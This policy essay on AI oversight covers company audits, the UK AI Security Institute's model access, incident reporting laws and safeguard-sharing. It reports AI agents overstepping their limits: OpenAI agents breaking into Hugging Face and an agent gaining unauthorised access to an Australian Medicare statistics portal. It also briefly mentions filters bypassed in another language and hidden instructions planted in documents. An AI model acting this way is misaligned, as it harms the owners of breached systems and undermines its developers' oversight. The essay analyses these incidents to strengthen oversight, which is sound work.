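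### Looking at the company as well as the model

Even complete access to a model would not show a public body what the company does with it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter in which ten members of the US House of Representatives pointed out that OpenAI was unaware for roughly a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A public body that saw only what OpenAI handed over would not have known either. Someone inside the company with access to its live logs might have noticed, but only if they were watching that test.

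In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine AI companies as a whole. Outside experts would use secure access to private information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would judge its practices against relevant standards. They would look at how the company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions. The audits would also cover unreliable behaviour, and Brundage and colleagues mention false medical information as a failure that developers already need to prevent. Such an audit could therefore be more useful to a hospital than a test for weapons knowledge.

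Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

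Deep access to a model does not guarantee a high level of assurance. Suppose AISI receives white-box access and finds nothing dangerous, but cannot confirm that the company sold the same version. The hospital then still has only the developer's word for the first row of its safety case. An auditor with access to the company's release records might settle the question. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, as they might after an unannounced update.

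An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, set standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits. The proposed safeguards still seem sensible, but nobody has yet measured whether audits at AAL-2 would find more faults in frontier companies.

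An evaluator who works inside a company can find things that an occasional audit would miss. But the company can decide what she sees and when she leaves. She might work there for a year and read every incident log, yet need the company's permission to tell AISI about any of it. Her presence would then reassure the public more than it should. A useful agreement would let her report serious findings directly to a named public body and prevent the company from removing her because of them.

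Some company leaders say they would accept legal duties of this kind. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A legal duty would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the company could accept inspection without worrying that a rival would save time and money by refusing it.

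### Hiring and borrowing staff

A former employee can tell a public body things it would not have thought to ask about. She may know which safety test her colleagues distrusted, or which checks they skipped before a deadline. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI has attracted leading technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector.

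A former employee's knowledge of a developer's models goes out of date quickly. Someone who left in January has no direct knowledge of a model trained in September. She may also have signed an agreement not to discuss what she saw. Former employees told a Commons committee in 2026 that contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns. A secondment, in which a company lends an employee to a public body for a fixed period, would provide more recent knowledge. But a seconded employee expects to return to the company, and her next promotion may depend on the people whose model she is testing.

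People also move from government to the companies. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired the UK's research funding agency ARIA, took a lobbying role at Anthropic. The government reportedly allowed him to keep both positions at first, and Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business involving the company, but he resigned from ARIA within days. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the committee's chair asked the government how it had assessed the conflict of interest and whether it would review its rules on such moves. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

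ARIA does not test frontier models for the government, and neither letter alleges that Clifford passed on any information. The problem would be more serious at AISI, where one employee might know the unpublished weaknesses of models from several competing companies. A waiting period before she could join one of those companies would reduce the risk, but it would make the job less attractive to someone who could earn more elsewhere.

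### How the UK lost access and regained it

The UK set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 but gave it no legal power to demand access to models. Developers provide access under voluntary agreements, often before release. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to the minister Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities.

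MPs worried that the agreements might not last. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that in 2024 a Commons committee feared the institute would have trouble getting unreleased models without a power to compel companies. In January 2025 the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing. That might not have solved the problem, because the stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Six months later another minister promised AI legislation, according to Clark's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the government had not produced a bill by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

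On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

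On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

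Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's report on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, also relayed The Telegraph's report. The interruption may have lasted longer, because the White House made its request before Politico reported it. It would be about 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

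Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that model. In October Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. Argon is Google's model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement is weak evidence that their newest models had become available again. Narayan said he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

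The White House had asked for a delay, which can do nearly as much damage as a refusal. Suppose a developer has a model ready four weeks before release. If AISI and the US agencies test it at the same time, both have four weeks. If AISI has to wait for a three-week US review, it has only one week and may find a serious fault too late for the developer to fix before launch.

### What MPs asked for

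In October 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evidence to the Commons business committee. According to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", and offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI had run the tests, set the standard and judged the result, and the committee had no way to find out how close OpenAI's other models had come to failing.

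The committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, in November. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the report found that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. It listed ten weaknesses in UK safeguards, including the lack of a legal power to access models and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims.

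The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent verification, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or ban a release. AISI would supply technical evidence, while ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a significant change to a system would require a new assessment. The committee also wants the law to require companies to report incidents.

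Two months earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a single AI regulator. Existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release that poses an unacceptable risk, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A medicines or banking regulator may therefore be unable to investigate a fault that began with the developer until it causes harm at a hospital or bank.

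The government had given a different view of AISI's role in April. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer about compulsory safety assessments, said that the UK should regulate most AI at the point of use and that AISI's job was to build up evidence about risks. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went somewhat further on 30 November, telling MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He also offered AISI's help to AI companies and other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, a statement published the next day. His proposals depend on the companies' cooperation and an international agreement he hopes to reach in 2027. They would not give AISI the legal power to demand a model.

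The same statement mentions another £500 million from the Budget. This money has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier testing, so it is not AISI's budget.

Burnham's sources show how much a government still depends on what companies choose to tell it. He had telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend to ask what they were seeing in their research. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, he also read MPs parts of a letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. AISI needs access to the companies' records or staff to find out how much of a model other AI systems built, because testing the finished model cannot reveal this.

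### American requests and European powers

Testing is voluntary in the United States too, but the US government has far more influence over American companies. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before and after release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for early government access to frontier models and classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. At a House subcommittee hearing two days later, the chairman said he would watch whether early access led to practical guidance for critical infrastructure operators (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

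A company may find such a request hard to refuse. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. Anthropic appears to have followed the request to withhold new models from AISI. The UK has no similar power over the company, so a voluntary agreement with AISI is much easier to break than one with the US government.

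CAISI's position is less secure. Congress has never formally authorised it, and the Commerce Secretary changed its name and focus in 2025. A draft bill from June 2026 would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would make CAISI harder to close, but the standards it developed would still be voluntary.

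The European Union has gone further towards making access compulsory. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use this power when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. The power is therefore more for investigating suspected problems than for routinely testing every model before release.

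### Whether the law should require access

Supporters of voluntary access can point to speed and trust. Testers who invent a better method can agree with the company to use it the same week, while a law might take years to change. An engineer may also be more willing to show a problem she does not yet understand to AISI than to a regulator that could stop the launch. But AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, even though De Zoete said it was in daily conversation with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

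A voluntary system also works worst with the companies that most need checking. Suppose five companies make frontier models, and four of them give AISI access. The fifth may have refused because its safeguards are poor, and nobody outside the company would know. A legal duty would cover all five, and would still apply if a company changed its leadership or no longer wanted to cooperate.

Even when the law compels a company to give access, a public body may learn little from it. A reluctant company could send 50,000 pages on the last permitted day, or provide the model the law requires without the help needed to test it. The public body also needs staff who can use what it receives, such as inspectors who know how to examine a model's internals.

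A British law requiring access would give better protection against a company that withdraws its cooperation than against a foreign government that forbids it. It would have been little help with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to US organisations, because the UK would find it difficult to demand a product that nobody was selling there. The UK could make testing a condition of future sales, but a company might then stay out of the British market, and neither AISI nor British hospitals and banks would have the model. If the US government banned the company from sharing the model, the company would face contradictory orders and would probably obey the American one. The EU has more bargaining power because its market is larger, but the Commission probably couldn't demand access to a model that never went on sale there either.

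The UK could combine the two approaches. The law could guarantee a minimum, such as 20 working days with each major model, a version without safeguards, and the right to publish conclusions. AISI and the companies could then agree on anything beyond that. This fits the committee's plan to separate AISI from the regulator, but someone would have to decide what AISI tells the regulator. Companies might become as guarded with AISI as with the regulator if AISI shared everything, but the regulator would need some of AISI's findings to make decisions with the best evidence. A written rule could require AISI to report serious findings at once and let it keep early, uncertain ones private while it investigates.

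### When testers depend on the companies they test

A tester that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. AISI built its reputation on early access to the most advanced models, and a harsh public report could lead a company to deny it access to the next model. The reported reason for withholding models in the two interruptions of September 2026 had nothing to do with AISI's findings, so they are not evidence that this has happened. But outsiders would have trouble telling if AISI softened a conclusion, because they can't see what it left out. OpenAI's legal right to block parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol created the same difficulty.

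Parliament can check AISI only if the institute answers its questions. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that MPs had asked to meet AISI in July and received no confirmation until September, when the institute proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. The delay may have been just poor administration, but it is still a bad sign in an organisation that sees confidential information on the public's behalf. In 2024 another Commons committee asked the institute to disclose which unreleased models it had tested, summarise the results and say whether it had requested any changes.

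The AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that it will not declare any AI system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. That is reasonable, since it cannot test every use. But a hospital manager who reads "tested by the AI Security Institute" in a sales brochure could easily mistake the phrase for approval, when AISI may have spent four days testing whether the model could help a hacker and never tested it on medical reports.

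AISI could reduce both problems by publishing a short record of every test. The record would include the model version, the number of days, the level of access, whether the safeguards were on, which risks the testers examined and whether the company could block publication. AISI could also list major models that companies declined to share. It could do all this without revealing dangerous techniques or trade secrets. A company that expected "three days, safeguards on, no internal records" to appear beside its model's name would have a reason to offer more access, even if no law required it.

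## Sharing incident reports and unpublished safety findings

A developer usually knows more about its model's failures than an outside tester could find in a few weeks. It has seen which safeguards broke, which fixes made no difference and what customers tried to do with the model. Much of this knowledge never leaves the company, though some of it would save hospitals and banks a lot of work.

### What companies know and do not publish

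Suppose the developer of the hospital's model tried to stop it from inventing follow-up intervals by having a second copy check each one. The check didn't help because both copies made the same mistakes, so the developer tried something else and never wrote up the failed attempt. If 40 hospitals later have the same idea and each spends 30 hours finding out that it doesn't work, they will waste 1,200 hours in total.

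Companies also hold back other kinds of knowledge that a deployer could use:

- **Failed safeguards**, such as a filter that stopped working when attackers wrote in another language.
- **Near misses**, such as an agent that tried to change a record it had no business changing and failed only because the system was down.
- **Misuse patterns**, such as the same hidden instruction turning up in documents from many customers.
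- **Internal methods**, such as a quick way to check whether an LLM judge agrees with experts.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes protections against misuse for weapons, has redactions like those in the company's safety roadmap. The redactions also cover analyses that Anthropic was still revising.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 online essay, collects accounts from people who have worked at the laboratories. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen saw more work on practical problems such as prompt injection and self-harm than on the most extreme risks. If so, much of the safety work that a hospital would want is unpublished.

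Some generative AI papers at Google DeepMind face a six-month embargo, according to a Financial Times report cited in the essay. Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that they were largely free to publish but had to weigh the benefit against the effort.

Laboratories almost certainly keep some safety research to themselves, but their reasons are much less clear. A company might want to be known as the safest, or avoid drawing attention to a problem it can't solve. It might also hide a safeguard that works but costs too much, since critics would ask why the company wasn't using it. More mundane reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most of the unpublished work. The remedy depends on the reason. An overworked team might happily post a two-page note if nobody expected a polished paper, but a company protecting a commercial advantage would need a stronger reason to share.

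The self-driving car industry offers some evidence that companies have a commercial motive to withhold safety information. The essay cites a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people in the industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and a reason not to share crash data.

### What the laboratories publish instead

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With help from one of OpenAI's models, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with risky uses and common failures, including medicine, finance, misinformation and hallucinations.

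Only about 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched. With credit for joint papers divided among the institutions, companies had written about nine papers on medical uses and universities about 53. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies use both every day.

The study probably missed some relevant work. Its medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper about diagnosis that used none of them. It also excluded system cards, and its sample ended before OpenAI released HealthBench or the study of Penda's clinics. But even if the true share for companies were twice as high, more than nine in ten of their papers would be about something else. The universities' share was also low, so corporate secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

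A company may also know less about its customers than outsiders assume. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing private details, covered people using Anthropic's own app but not businesses connecting through its programming interface. The hospital's tool uses such an interface, so Clio would have revealed nothing about it.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

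A new version of the hospital's model might sometimes skip the second page of a scanned letter. The developer could warn other companies that long scans cause errors. If a patient were seriously harmed, the law might require a formal report to a public authority. Meanwhile, someone would have to restore the old version and find the letters that the new one had misread.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. A government that creates only a reporting duty may receive reports that nobody is able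 to act on.

In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share safety information. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and worrying capabilities in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A recipient may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests, safeguards or monitoring.

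The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples or figures. It chose a narrow scope so that the right technical teams would receive information they could use. That scope is sensible, but it excludes the skipped page, which is neither an attack nor a dangerous capability. The hospital also isn't a member. The Forum is exploring ways to share information with governments and wants to offer safety tools more widely, which might eventually help deployers.

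The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid reporting a serious incident by first discussing it in a voluntary exchange. The law can address both concerns by basing the duty on what happened, regardless of where the company discussed it.

### How Australia learned about the Medicare incident

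In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened after the access, which took place on 18 June in the United States (early on 19 June in Australia).

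| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accessed the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline |
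| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the incident and another four to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself.

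The government lost time as well. OpenAI had written to an address where the public reports security flaws, so nobody read its email until a routine daily check. The agency rated the incident low-impact, and nine days passed before the news reached the national bodies responsible for AI and cybersecurity. Australia's cyber intelligence agency arranged a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, but the call was five days away. A named contact on each side could have saved most of that time.

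### How the Hugging Face disclosures differed

The July breach of Hugging Face became public much faster. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports on the incident. METR described how the agents had behaved and worked together, and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

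Outsiders had three detailed accounts about six weeks after the breach, while Australia received an email only after 12 weeks. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and gone public, which made it hard for OpenAI to delay, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare access. Two incidents can't establish a rule, and the Medicare access was also less serious and harder to find among billions of test and training runs. But they suggest that disclosure is least reliable when the victim has noticed nothing and so most needs to be told.

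OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a review it began after the Hugging Face breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Once people know a certain failure is possible, they can search old records for it. A company that had read only a vague statement about "unexpected model behaviour" wouldn't know what to search for.

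Searching is expensive, however. Kwon's company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. A small developer couldn't afford that, which is another reason for larger developers to describe the failures they find precisely enough that others can search for them cheaply.

### What a useful report contains

For the skipped page, a report from the developer should answer these questions:

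- Which model version had the fault, and between which dates did customers receive it?
- What went wrong, and with what kinds of document?
- Which safeguard should have caught the fault, and was it switched on?
- How did the company find the fault, and how sure is it of the cause?
- Which customers might the fault have affected?
- What should they do today, such as returning to the old version or reading long letters in full?
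- What does the company still not know, and when will it write again?

OpenAI's email to Services Australia met this standard fairly well. In it, OpenAI described what the agent had read and left behind, said what it had found no evidence of, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The main faults were that OpenAI sent the email too late and to the wrong address.

Different recipients need different parts of the report at different times. The schedule below is one reasonable option and assumes the company will correct its first notice later.

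| Recipient | What it most needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| An affected hospital or agency | What to check and what to switch off | Within a day |
| A regulator or specialist institute | The model version, the failed safeguard and the likely number of victims | Within three days |
| Other deployers of the same model | How to recognise the fault and work around it | As soon as there is something useful they can do |
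| Other developers | Enough technical detail to look for the same fault | Within a few weeks |
| The public | What happened, who suffered harm and what has changed | After the urgent repairs, by a date fixed in advance |

The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because they lead to hasty and unreliable reports. This is a fair objection to requiring a full explanation within 72 hours, but a much weaker one to requiring a short first notice giving the cause as unknown, followed by a fuller report a month later. The first notice alone would have been enough for Australia to take its portal offline in August.

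Hospitals have to report too, because developers rarely learn what happened to the patient. If clinicians find that the tool missed a line on the second page of a letter, the hospital can send the developer an invented letter that reproduces the fault, along with the model version and the date. This protects the patient's privacy and lets the developer test for the fault.

### What the laws require

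California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety policies, also requires reports of the most serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will add a shorter deadline from 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm and leaves the exact deadline open, but the EU's Code of Practice specifies one.

| Law | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly death or injury after a model is stolen or escapes control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, when the report goes to a suitable authority such as the police |
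| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice turns into two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

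The Medicare incident probably wouldn't have been reportable in California, since it injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. The EU's code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but a company could argue that access to aggregate health statistics was not serious. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system the agent entered, so a developer could comply fully while the victim remained unaware. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require that notice, but the portal contained no personal records.

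The American laws would not cover the skipped page, even if it delayed several cancer diagnoses. In the EU, the developer might have to report the harm if someone connected it to the model.

Australia is now planning a broader reporting duty. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The proposed duty would include misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, so it could cover an incident that harmed nobody. OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it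 would welcome mandatory reporting.

A legal deadline doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. Of the 165 data breaches that Services Australia had to report to the country's privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it reported 117 at least 50 days after learning of them, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. An earlier internal audit had found that the agency was missing the 30-day legal limit for assessing breaches. A new AI law would need someone to check the dates and penalise late reports.

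### Building a safeguard together

A public body and a company can develop safeguards together as well as exchange reports. Anthropic worked with the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the department's laboratories to develop a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it announced in August 2025.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated artificial prompts to test it, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct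 labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

Neither side could easily have done this alone, because Anthropic lacked the classified knowledge needed to tell which technical questions matter to someone building a weapon. The NNSA had that knowledge but no access to Anthropic's systems or its users' conversations. Artificial prompts let them test the classifier without exposing classified information or users' private conversations.

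The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, which made 96.2% of its labels correct. These figures also reveal what was in the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of all the prompts:

harmful share of the test = 0.038 / 0.052 = about 73%

If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the rule of three implies that the actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. That would be far too high for ordinary traffic, where almost every conversation about nuclear weapons is innocent.

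In use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging conversations that were only about current affairs. A further check, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic was using it on only part of its traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic has published no error rate for real conversations.

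Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. A poisons information service could build its filter with a developer in the same way and test it on invented patients, so the service wouldn't have to share real patient records. The developer wouldn't have to reveal how it trained the model.

### Removing the obstacles to sharing

Companies have several reasons to withhold incident reports and safety findings, some of them good. Trade secrets are often the easiest concern to address, because a warning rarely has to include them. If a company warns a hospital that "the tool may use the wrong date when a letter mentions two scans," the hospital knows what to test but learns nothing about the model's design. Other developers may need more detail, which the Forum's agreement protects by limiting how they can use it. If the safeguard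 itself is the secret, an outside auditor could confirm that it works.

When a report contains dangerous details, different readers should get different versions. A developer repairing the flaw needs to know how the attack works, while a hospital using the system needs to know the symptoms and a workaround. The public version can wait until the repair is finished. A company might call a finding dangerous when it is merely embarrassing, so an independent body such as AISI should be able to read what the company removed.

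Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing on prices or restricting what they sell. Two developers that compare failed filters are unlikely to harm their customers. The legal risk would be greater if they also discussed prices and launch dates or agreed not to release a certain product. The Frontier Model Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to keep its exchange within antitrust law. Companies can reduce the risk by setting written limits on what may be discussed, having a lawyer at meetings and using an intermediary to remove commercial details. Each company should also decide for itself what to do with the information. If that still seems too risky, companies can report to a public body, which can warn everyone.

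Liability is a harder problem, because a frank report may become evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues recommend legal protection for companies that open their records to researchers. Australia is expected to give some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A law could reduce fines for companies that report promptly, but it should preserve an injured patient's right to compensation. Otherwise, a company could escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it quickly.

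The opposite worry is that public-records law will make a confidential report public once a government holds it. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public-records act, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries. But a complete exemption can hide a government's mistakes as well as a company's secrets. Outsiders learned of the unread message and the nine-day delay from the Australian emails, which became public because a senator asked for them. The emails also show that a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The government still hasn't released the full review of the incident. A better rule might keep a report confidential for a fixed period and then publish it without the dangerous parts.

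### How far bank reporting is a model

Strauss and colleagues see the reporting scheme under the US Bank Secrecy Act as a possible model. A bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network when it detects a transaction that may involve a crime. The law protects the bank from civil liability for reports made in good faith, keeps the reports secret and sets penalties for failing to file.

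A similar law could give AI developers a single recipient for reports, a clear duty to report and less fear of being sued. But a bank usually reports a customer's behaviour, whereas an AI developer would often be reporting its own failure. Legal protection therefore has a greater downside for the public in AI, because the party it protects may have caused the harm. The secrecy rule also suits AI poorly. Banks are barred from revealing that a report exists because a warning could help the suspect escape, but a hospital needs to know that a model is faulty before using it on more patients.

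Aviation's confidential reporting is closer in that respect. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. Because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, people can report without confessing directly to the authority that could suspend their licence. This anonymity would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake on the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies make frontier models, and a few technical details could identify the company. Anonymity would work better for hospitals, because hundreds of them might use the same model.

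Strauss and colleagues also propose that companies provide privacy-protected records of how their systems behave in use, which would be more continuous than reports. Approved academics would get small samples, accredited auditors would get more, and regulators would get the most. The records would include model version numbers, so an auditor could check which version the hospital's tool was using on a given day.

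## Passing the knowledge on to sector regulators and operators

Suppose AISI discovers that the model behind the hospital's tool skips pages in long scanned letters. AISI can tell the developer, but it does not oversee hospitals and probably has no list of those that use the model. A health regulator or a regional health body would have to pass the warning on, and a clinic with three doctors would need a version it could use the same day.

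There are four main ways to get this kind of knowledge to the organisations that need it.

| Means | What a hospital or bank receives | What it needs to make use of it | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Free software for running tests | A programmer, test cases and someone who knows the right answers | AISI's Inspect |
| Guidance and briefings | A warning or a list of steps | Someone with the time to read it and the authority to act | The meetings about Claude Mythos Preview |
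| Restricted access to a model | Early use of a model that finds security flaws | Engineers who can confirm and repair what it finds | Anthropic's Project Glasswing |
| Certified private testers | Tests by a firm whose competence someone has checked | Money, or a vendor that pays | A proposal for the UK |

### Setting up an evaluation in Inspect

AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as open source in May 2024. In AISI's *Tutorial*, an evaluation has three parts. The dataset is the list of test cases, usually with the correct answer to each. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. It can be a single request to a model or an agent that works through many steps. The scorer grades the answers.

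The hospital could set up a test of its tool like this:

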